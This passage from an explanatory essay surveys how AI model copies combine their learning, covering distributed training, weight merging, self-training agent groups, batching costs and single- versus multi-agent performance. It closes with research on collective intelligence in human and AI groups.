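Large companies can now train this way across data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which no copy of the model waits for the others. A central program merges updates from whichever copies have sent them, giving more influence to those that have processed more text. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. In tests with its Gemma 4 models,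 average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

### Merging after separate training

Engineers can also combine models just once, after each has finished training. The simplest method, called a model soup, averages the weights of several versions of the same base model. A more general method is task arithmetic. It subtracts the base model's weights θ₀ from the weights θᵢ of each specialist, which leaves a "task vector" of everything that the extra training changed. It then adds these changes to the base model:

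τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

merged weights = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)

The number λ controls the strength of the changes. If λ is 1/k, the result is the plain average of the specialists. The merged model is the same size as one specialist and takes the same compute to run, whereas a team of k specialists takes about k times as much.

Merging works best when the models started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network 600 different images. When both started from the same random weights, averaging their trained weights produced a network with much lower error on the full collection of images than either original. When they started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. A network can do the same job with its internal units in a different order, so averaging two networks that started differently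 mixes weights that have unrelated roles.

Specialists trained from the same original model can still interfere with each other when their weights are averaged. If training in mathematics raises a weight by 0.3 and training in law lowers it by 0.3, averaging leaves it unchanged and both skills may suffer. To reduce such conflicts, a method called TIES discards the smallest changes, chooses the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

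Averaging two specialist models can weaken what they learned even when their changes don't conflict, because it halves whatever only one of them learned. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared two agents trained on easier and harder versions of the same kind of task. Their changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. TIES therefore had few systematic conflicts to resolve and gave much the same results as a method close to plain averaging.

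### How many models can be merged

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and programming. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. The average loss of a merge of k specialists followed the formula

loss = L + A/(k + b)

where L, A and b are constants for a given size of model. Each further specialist helps less than the last. Five of the nine gave 85% of the total improvement and six gave 90%. Scores on practical tests levelled off sooner, after about three specialists.

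The average loss kept falling slightly up to nine specialists, but *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) reports that two other merging methods performed best with fewer than ten and got worse as more were added. It attributes the decline to redundancy among the changes. The measures and methods differ, so these results don't establish a single maximum number. They do suggest that a company with a hundred specialised copies shouldn't expect to merge them all without weakening some of their skills.

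Training specialists for longer can make the model merged from them less accurate, even when the specialists themselves improve. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), longer training raised the accuracy of language specialists from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered that of their merges by at least 2.4 points. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect depends on the merging method. Plain averages got much worse when the specialists had trained for too long, while methods that discard many of the changes made in training did best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point. An operator who wants to merge copies may therefore have to plan their training around the merge.

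### Against the best parent and joint training

A merged model usually performs somewhat worse than both the best specialist in each skill and a single model trained on all the data.

*Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) merged five specialist models, one each for following instructions, mathematics, languages, programming and safety. The specialists averaged 48.46 when each was tested on its own skill. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 33.26, and merging them with TIES produced one that scored 36.77. The paper's own method reached 45.38, and an extended version reached 47.61. A single model can thus keep nearly all of the five specialists' skills if the merging method is good.

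McClendon also trained a joint model on the data of both specialists, and tested every model on 168 tasks that involve using simulated apps.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in easier tasks | 21 | 0.379 |
| Specialist in harder tasks | 23 | 0.523 |
| Merged with TIES | 24 | 0.446 |
| Merged with another method, RAM+ | 26 | 0.459 |
| Joint model | 27 | 0.539 |

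The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, so McClendon's conclusion that merging "matches" joint training means only that this test detected no reliable difference between them. On partial credit, the joint model and the specialist in harder tasks did reliably better than the merges. Even this is uncertain, because McClendon trained each model only once. Choosing the better specialist for each task in hindsight would have scored 0.581, more than the joint model. Neither merging nor joint training therefore clearly produced an ability that the two specialists lacked.

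*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) combined four specialist models for choosing among options, and found that joint training worked better than merging their weights or averaging their predictions. But joint training requires someone to collect all the data in one place and do another training run. Merging avoids both and lets teams work separately. The company Cohere built its *Command A* (2025) model by merging specialists from different teams, and reports that the merged model performed nearly as well as the specialists.

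### Groups that train on their own work

The copies described so far learned from data that someone gave them. He and colleagues instead trained groups of four copies on what the copies produced together. In each round, the group works on new problems, software accepts or rejects the results, and training on the accepted results produces new weights. All four copies switch to the new weights only if a group using them beats the current group on fresh problems by a set margin.

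They ran this procedure with Qwen3.5-9B on three tasks. PlanBench involves finding a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. The second task was a set of new hidden-profile problems in the style of HiddenBench. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own.

| Task | Group's result before and after | Generations | What checked the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
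| PlanBench | 61.3% to 95.0% | 4 | A simulator that carried out each plan |
| Hidden profiles | 50.9% to 88.6% | 5 | Agreement with the answer that at least three of four untrained copies gave when they had all the facts |
| Hanabi | 0 to about 4.5 points out of 25 | 6 | The score of the game |

No human wrote answers for these checks. The plan simulator and the Hanabi score are reliable verifiers, but many tasks have nothing like them. The hidden-profile check is less reliable because the untrained copies could agree on a wrong answer.

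On PlanBench, the members improved along with the group. One agent's final plan, written after reading the others' drafts, was valid 42.3% of the time at first and 77.3% after four generations. Its first draft, written alone, went from 37.1% valid to 67.2%. The group also got better at choosing among its members' plans. At first, at least one member had a valid plan for 68.3% of the problems, but the group submitted one for only 61.3%. By the fourth generation, both figures were 95.0%.

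He and colleagues did not train single agents on their own PlanBench plans, so one agent with a simulator might have improved as much. Part of the rise may also come from shorter thinking, since the share of the model's replies that ran into the length limit fell from 59.8% to 26.5%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the 9B model on opening messages from debates about hidden-profile problems. Software selected the messages without an answer key, accepting only those that stated every fact the sender alone held and took no position on the answer. After one generation, a single agent with all the facts was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% before. But when the facts were split among members, the group's accuracy rose 17.7 percentage points on problems that agents from both generations could solve alone when given all the facts. The training had taught the copies to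 tell each other what they knew, without making them better at solving the problems.

This is good evidence that a group can improve without smarter members. A second generation added another 6.4 points, though single agents became slightly less accurate.

Training on checked work can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Hanabi, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Early versions avoided this by playing fewer cards, because the filter had removed every uncertain play from their training examples. The final score of 4.5 out of 25 is still poor, but a comparison run that kept training on games from one fixed generation levelled off near 2.9, so learning from each generation's better games helped.

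### Teaching, writing and culture

People cannot average what they have learned. A teacher has to explain and demonstrate a skill, and the student has to practise it, often for years. Writing lets one person teach millions, including people not yet born, but each reader still has to learn the material. Many skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words.

This slow process has nevertheless produced cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits methods that no one could have invented alone and improves some of them. The AI generations in the work of He and colleagues similarly start from the best results of the one before. Several of these generations can pass in days, whereas a human generation takes decades.

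One advantage of slow transfer is that it keeps learners different. Students have different teachers, remember different parts of a lesson and combine it with other experience. Some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements, and they can adopt a teacher's method without the teacher's errors. When engineers average the copies' weights and send the result to every copy, the copies become identical again. A bad lesson then reaches all of them, and no copy with the old weights remains to detect the problem.

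The earlier experiment with data scientists showed a similar drawback, since the groups that were slow to share ended up with better solutions. The participants copied solutions, not weights, so the experiment only suggests what frequent merging might do to a population of AI agents.

Operators could get some of the benefits of both sharing and variety. They can keep the old weights as a backup, whereas a school can't restore its teachers to an earlier state. They could also train several lines of copies separately for long periods and occasionally merge or compare them. But copies that train apart for longer may become harder to merge, so preserving variety may make it harder to share what they learn.

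### How fast a lesson reaches every copy

AI copies can share what one of them has learned by loading the same updated weights. Once a developer has those weights, any number of machines can load them, but turning one agent's experience into better weights is the slow part.

In 2024 Loughborough University's *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence is similar to* Star Trek's Borg described plans for networks of AI systems that keep learning and share their knowledge instantly. It contrasted these with models such as ChatGPT, which were "unable to continue learning" after training. That is still generally true, so what one user teaches a chatbot doesn't reach other users' copies unless the developer trains on the conversation or stores the lesson where the other copies can read it.

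The training itself can be quick. He and colleagues needed 17 to 27 minutes on four processors to train each new generation of the 9B model. But they also had to generate examples, check them and test the result. Three of eight rounds on hidden profiles and four of ten on Hanabi produced no version good enough to adopt. A commercial developer also has to make sure that a new lesson hasn't damaged other skills or exposed a customer's private data.

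Many copies of a model pool their experience quickly during training. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 groups of machines ran a model on problems and sent their attempts to a central trainer. The trainer used the scored attempts to update the model's weights and sent the new weights back to the machines. In this kind of training, the copies are often only two to five updates behind the newest version. But this training requires problems that software can score, and most of the work agents do has no such score.

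After deployment, text is the usual way to share lessons quickly. An agent can write its lessons in a shared log or a memory file, and the software can add them to other agents' context. One of Park and colleagues' agents, for example, rebuilt a teammate's packing method from a short message. Such notes take effect immediately, and people can read, correct or delete them. They also take up space in the context window and use tokens every time an agent reads them. An agent may miss a relevant note or misapply it.

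Notes are best for facts and short procedures. Loughborough University gives the example of an AI system that detects a cyberattack and alerts the others. A line in a shared file could warn thousands of agents about that attack within seconds. Making them all better at recognising new kinds of attack would probably take another round of training.

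## One larger mind or many on the same hardware

An AI operator can use the chips that run ten agents to run one larger model instead, or to let one agent think for ten times as long. A firm can't similarly combine ten average analysts into one brilliant one. The operator does need a larger model that already exists, because training one takes far more computing power than running it.

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with ten times as many weights therefore produces roughly a tenth as many tokens with the same amount of computation. An operator can use a fixed amount of computation for fewer tokens from a larger model, a long text from one agent, or shorter texts from many agents.

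*Parallel-Probe* (2026) measures computation in tokens. By that measure, four agents that each write 4,000 tokens at the same time use as much computation as one agent that writes 16,000, but they finish in about a quarter of the time.

### Why extra copies are cheap

For every token a model writes, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes much longer than the arithmetic for one token, so a chip that serves one agent is mostly waiting. If it serves many copies at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Engineers call this batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for short texts on one chip:

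time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and b is the number of agents. Each second, the chip reads B bytes and performs C operations.

A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each might run on a chip roughly like Nvidia's H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes and performs 990 trillion operations a second. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one agent's token takes 0.016 milliseconds. In theory, about 295 copies can each write a token in the time one would need alone.

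Real gains are smaller because each agent also has its own key-value cache, the memory of its text. *SnowballCost* (2026) points out that batching doesn't let agents share the reading of these caches, so it helps less as the texts get longer. If the model above has the design of Llama 3 8B, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. By the same reasoning, 32 agents with texts of that length would produce about ten times as many tokens as one agent, not 32 times as many.

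*Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) measured the trade-off on a small device. Increasing the number of simultaneous requests from 32 to 128 raised a Llama model's output from 184 to 558 tokens a second, but each batch took 22 seconds instead of 10.

Only agents with the same weights can share a read of those weights from memory. A team of different models makes fewer shared mistakes but gives up some of this saving. Commercial services batch requests from many customers, so even one agent already benefits from sharing. Extra copies add the least hardware time when an operator's hardware works on a single problem.

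### Why one thinker has a speed limit

An operator can also divide one model's weights among several chips, so that each reads only a part. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer before the model can write the next token. In Erdil's model, this delay grows with the square root of the number of chips, G. For a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, on chips like the one above, his formula gives

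milliseconds per token = 41.8/G + 0.64 × (√G − 1)

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 221 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The first row is hypothetical, because the AI model wouldn't fit in one H100's memory. The agent is fastest with about 26 chips, and adding more slows it down, even with an unlimited budget. Erdil calls the model behind these estimates crude. Very large installations could reduce delays by connecting their chips in a different pattern, and specialised chips can be faster. Still, its predictions roughly matched commercial services, the fastest of which ran an AI model of this size at about 150 tokens a second.

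The same 26 chips could in theory serve about 295 agents at full speed if their texts were short. Using them for one agent leaves almost all their arithmetic capacity idle. An operator with 2,600 chips can't make that agent a hundred times faster, but can run a larger model or many more copies. This is a strong reason to use groups, even if their members waste some effort.

### One long chain of thought or many short ones

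Experiments have had mixed results on whether one long chain of reasoning beats a vote among many separate answers when both get the same number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on graduate-level science questions. One agent that repeatedly refined its reasoning beat a vote among independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *ParaThinker* (2025) used far larger budgets and found that a vote among 64 answers, with up to 32,000 tokens each, scored much higher than a single chain under the same total limit.

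The difference in budgets may explain this. Dividing a few thousand tokens among several agents can leave each with too few to finish its reasoning, while a chain of reasoning that is already long may gain little from more tokens. But the two papers used different tests and methods, so this is only a plausible explanation.

How much voting helps also depends on the task, because a vote can't supply an intermediate result that none of the voters worked out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of steps. When Gemma 3 models answered without thinking first, voting over several answers did only slightly better than a single answer, even with as many tokens as thinking would have used. Thinking helped much more, and so did using a larger model.

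### The information argument for one agent

Agents in a group can also communicate, but Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that an ideal agent with the whole context has nothing to gain from this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that one agent could read, and M the messages that a group writes from C. The messages depend on Y only through C, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

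I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one thing contains about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

The argument also works without information theory. A single agent with all of C could write the group's messages to itself and apply the group's rule for turning them into an answer. Its best possible error rate is therefore no higher than the group's, and it may be lower if the messages left something out.

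Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that town's founder. They gave a single agent and five kinds of groups the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows the average results of four models on two tests.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
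| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups' lead at 100 tokens comes largely from Google's Gemini models, whose limits on thinking were loose. Groups often produced more visible thinking than a single agent under the same nominal limit. With larger budgets, a single agent did better than a sequence of agents, and agents debating each other did almost as well as the single agent.

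Each method also solved some questions that the other missed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequence was right on 72. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but more often led it away from the question.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much can be lost when agents have to communicate. In a hidden-profile test, a small Llama model with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens per question. When five copies each had part of the evidence and debated for three rounds, they used 23,604 tokens and scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Other models can do far better when the software makes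 them share the facts, as He and colleagues found with fact forwarding.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine studies of groups. In 474 comparisons, groups scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than votes among independent answers or methods with the same resource limit. The gap was 1.2 points when only the comparisons with matched limits were counted. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so the average may not represent the whole field.

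### Where a single agent falls short

The theorem compares ideal readers, and no real agent is one. It also leaves out the work of reasoning. The message "8,633 = 89 × 97" adds no information for someone who already knows the number 8,633, but it saves them the work of finding the factors. On a fixed computing budget, one agent would have to do that work too, but several agents can share it and finish sooner.

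Sometimes one agent can't hold the whole context, as in the DocSweep test, and even a text that fits may be hard to use. Tran and Kiela gave a Qwen model 1,000 thinking tokens and replaced random parts of the context with unrelated tokens. One agent did better than a sequence of agents when 30% was replaced, but the sequence was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better, so a longer or messier text doesn't automatically favour a group.

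Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives another reason to divide long jobs. An agent that does five separate subtasks in a row still has the first four in its cache during the fifth. If each subtask takes the same number of tokens, it reads about five times as much cached text in total as five agents that do one subtask each. The single agent could avoid this by clearing its context between subtasks, but it would lose anything it hadn't written down.

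Anthropic's 2025 research system was an early commercial product that used these advantages. A lead agent planned the search and sent out other agents, each with its own context window, to search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. In one example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running helpers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

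But the company's single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". It did not report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. Epoch AI argues that a model of the time couldn't have used that many tokens well in a single context window. If so, splitting the work across several windows would itself help.

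A second agent can also check the first one's work without having read the reasoning that led to a mistake. Whether a check helps depends on how often it makes things worse. Suppose that a fraction p of the answers are right at first, and that the check corrects a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction d of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

This is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). If a check corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it raises accuracy by 5 points when the first agent is right half the time, but lowers it by 7 points when the first agent is right 90% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same limit for rounds of debate. A reliable verifier raises the limit towards 100%, because it almost never rejects a right answer.

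### When more agents stop helping

The formula suggests that better agents should gain less from working together. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) looks for this pattern in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising agents. It covers six benchmarks and five arrangements: one agent, independent agents, a team with a coordinator, a team of equals, and a mixture of the last two. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all arrangements had the same tools, prompts and computing budgets.

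The detailed results below are from the latest version of the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | One agent | Change with a group, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Computing tasks in a terminal | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
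| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could examine news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the coordinator combined their findings. Accuracy rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of dependent steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The independent agents did worst, at 17.0%, partly because the software just joined their outputs, without a vote.

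Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether a group would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), each of which paired a model with either software repair or terminal tasks. Each score came from only 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 points. When a single agent scores high by luck, a group will probably score lower, so chance can produce part of the pattern.

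Below the threshold, one agent's score is a poor guide to whether adding agents will help. One agent scored about 35% on both financial analysis and terminal tasks, but a group with a coordinator scored 81% higher on financial analysis and 19% lower on terminal tasks. How well a job divides into parts seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is. The budgets may also have been less equal than intended, because they capped the total number of steps, but groups took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as one agent.

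The researchers' claims became more modest in later versions. The first preprint covered 180 combinations and four benchmarks, and its statistical model explained 51% of the variation in held-out results. With six benchmarks, the figure fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of ability. The earlier finding that groups do worse on tasks with many tools became less certain. The term that produces the 45% threshold also lost some support when the researchers accounted for correlations among results from the same benchmark. The journal version calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

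The later preprint also makes the increase in errors look smaller. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of the first version, reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. The later preprint explains that this figure is an estimate from the agents' working records. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

The threshold depends on both the model and the task, so better models don't make groups useless as long as the tasks get harder too. The teams that shared progress on ARC-AGI-3 gained most on games that a single agent almost never solved.

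### Paying for a stronger model instead

An operator who wants better answers can also switch to a stronger model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5 on 350 tasks. Opus made one attempt at each task, while the cheap models could also make several attempts, compare plans or revise their work. The best cheap model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The costs below are averages per task.

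| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.0% ($0.103) | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) |
| Programming | 93.0% ($0.028) | 99.0% ($0.013) | 99.0% ($0.027) |
| Using apps | 92.5% ($0.097) | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) |
| Terminal tasks | 43.3% ($1.93) | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) |

In mathematics, Flash with extra computation cost more than Opus and was still less accurate. In programming, Flash was better and cheaper than Opus with a single attempt. On the other tasks, extra computation closed almost none of the gap between the two. Prices only roughly indicate how much hardware a model uses, because they also reflect the seller's profit and discounts.

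The selection method also mattered. When the cheap models each wrote three programs per problem, choosing the program that passed the most public test examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while letting the model choose gave 376. Part of the gap arose because the model sometimes failed to return a usable choice.

A group of agents can outperform a single copy of the same model, but that doesn't show that a group is the best use of the hardware. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. After practice, a group built on Llama 3.1 solved 57% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.9% for one agent. The system's developers plan to compare training a stronger model, giving one model more computation per problem, and using more agents, with the same computing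 budget for each.

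## Whether a group has a general ability of its own

The benefit of working in a group varies widely from task to task. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents did better than single agents on financial analysis but much worse on planning in Minecraft. Individual people are more consistent. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. If groups were equally consistent, a manager could use a short test to decide which groups to trust with new work.

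### One factor behind many tasks

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a general group ability in 192 groups with 699 members in total. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

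Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. Woolley and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a single underlying score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in results. If every pair of k tasks correlates at r, that score accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

In Woolley and colleagues' first study, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores on five tasks, and the next factor accounted for only 18%. The first factor would account for 20% if the tasks were unrelated, and 42% if they correlated at 0.28. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first two factors accounted for 44% and 20%. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor, which psychologists call g, usually accounts for 30% to 50%. Woolley and colleagues named the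 group version c.

A group's c score also predicted how well it did on a new task. The correlation was 0.52 for checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design problem in the second study. But c correlated only weakly with the members' individual intelligence, at 0.15 for their average score and 0.19 for the highest score.

Three other things predicted c somewhat better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes (0.26) or if they included more women (0.23), mostly because women did better on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). These are correlations, so they don't show that having people take turns would make a group more intelligent.

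### Whose intelligence is it?

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups that worked by text chat, as they report in *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017). Across 86 groups with 324 members in total, the average correlation between tasks was −0.05. The choice of tasks doesn't explain this, because a general factor did appear when 91 people did the same tasks alone, and it correlated with a standard intelligence test.

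*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that the largest factor in the chat experiment explained 42% of the variance, about the same as Woolley's. But only half of the correlations between tasks were positive. A factor can be that large because groups that are good at one task are bad at another, so its size alone doesn't show that groups have a general ability.

Text chat may not explain the failure either. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, by members of Woolley's team, found the factor in 36 groups that could only type, where it explained 41% of the variance, compared with 49% in 32 groups that talked face to face.

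Bates and Gupta also found a general factor, but traced it to the members' individual intelligence. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), which covers three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 would explain about 2%. With Woolley's 192 groups, a true correlation above about 0.29 would be unlikely to show up as 0.15. Chance alone therefore can't account for the gap, and the studies must also differ in their tests, tasks or statistical methods.

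*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for c, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c explained 44% of the variance. The way a group worked together predicted c best, followed by its members' individual skill, which mattered more than in the original paper. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object that Riedl's team used only its own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out most studies with conflicting results. Their own experiment found two factors instead of one, but it had only 29 groups, too few to settle the matter.

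Rowe, Hattie and Hester had already noticed that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Their review found that performance on separate tasks had a correlation of 0.26 with c and only 0.06 with members' average intelligence. However, the second figure comes from five samples, and three earlier reviews of group performance put the correlation with members' intelligence at 0.28, which would make it as good a predictor as c. Human groups probably do perform somewhat consistently across tasks, but the evidence that they have an ability separate from their members' abilities comes mainly from one team of researchers.

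### Information that only the whole contains

Repeating Woolley's test with AI would require many different groups to complete the same set of tasks. Even then, a general factor might appear only because groups built from stronger models do better at everything. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead asks whether a group's behaviour contains information that its members' separate behaviour does not.

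Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and V is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or". Knowing one agent's choice tells you nothing about V, because the other agent is equally likely to match it or not. Knowing both choices tells you V exactly, which is one bit of information. Information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

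total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

In the example, the whole bit is synergistic. If both agents always made the same choice and the target was that choice, the bit would be redundant, because either agent's choice alone would determine the target.

Riedl applies this idea to groups that change over time. Suppose that in each round, the two agents either both switch or both stay, at random. V then never changes, so its present value predicts its next value perfectly, while neither agent's choice predicts it at all. One of Riedl's tests subtracts the predictions of the parts from that of the whole:

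score = I(V now; V next) − the sum over agents of I(agent's choice now; V next)

Here I is mutual information, and the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive score means that the group as a whole predicts its future better than its members do separately. The sum counts information that agents share once for each agent, which can make the score negative, so Riedl also measured synergy between pairs directly. The two agents in the example have the maximum possible synergy but aren't solving a problem.

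### The guessing game

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The software then reports only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the total falls by 50 and may end up too low. They do better if some change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

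Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the rest, each agent received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

Signs of synergy appeared in all three conditions, but only when the groups were analysed together. When each group was tested separately, about 3.5% passed the whole-against-parts test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce.

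Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this effect. Only with that instruction did the current guesses of three agents help to predict the group's next error, but they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among them. Riedl therefore attributes the groups' steadier behaviour to agents aligning with one another, not to a more complex kind of synergy.

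The groups with these instructions didn't win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl cautions that both develop alongside performance, so it is hard to tell what causes what. He adds that future work needs to connect synergy with performance more directly. The study covers only one game and doesn't compare groups with a single agent. A lone agent that chose the whole total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time.

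In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared how human groups of 2 to 17 players and AI groups of the same sizes play this game. In games where the feedback included the size of the error, human groups lowered a total that was 20 too high by about 15 on average. AI groups lowered it by about 28, so they tended to swing back and forth around the target. In the large human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess for an entire game, which no AI player did, and this made the total easier for the others to control.

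Human groups also improved from game to game, while most AI groups did not. But groups of DeepSeek-V3 told to reason step by step needed fewer rounds than human groups in three of the six combinations of group size and feedback.

### Testing a society of two million agents

The *Superminds Test* measures a group by what it achieves. Li and colleagues placed their own agents on MoltBook, the social network for AI agents. These agents posed as ordinary users, posted three kinds of task, and waited for others to reply.

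| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
| School mathematics, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Continuing a number sequence | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued it correctly |

The society answered 0.14% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 alone and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. It also did worse on the 35 questions that attracted comments. It answered three of them correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven, although these numbers are small. About three-quarters of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant.

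In the mathematics task, eleven of the twelve solutions attempted in the comments combined the scattered facts correctly, which suggests that ability was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues blame the lack of interaction. Across the platform, even popular posts mostly attracted single replies that led to no further discussion.

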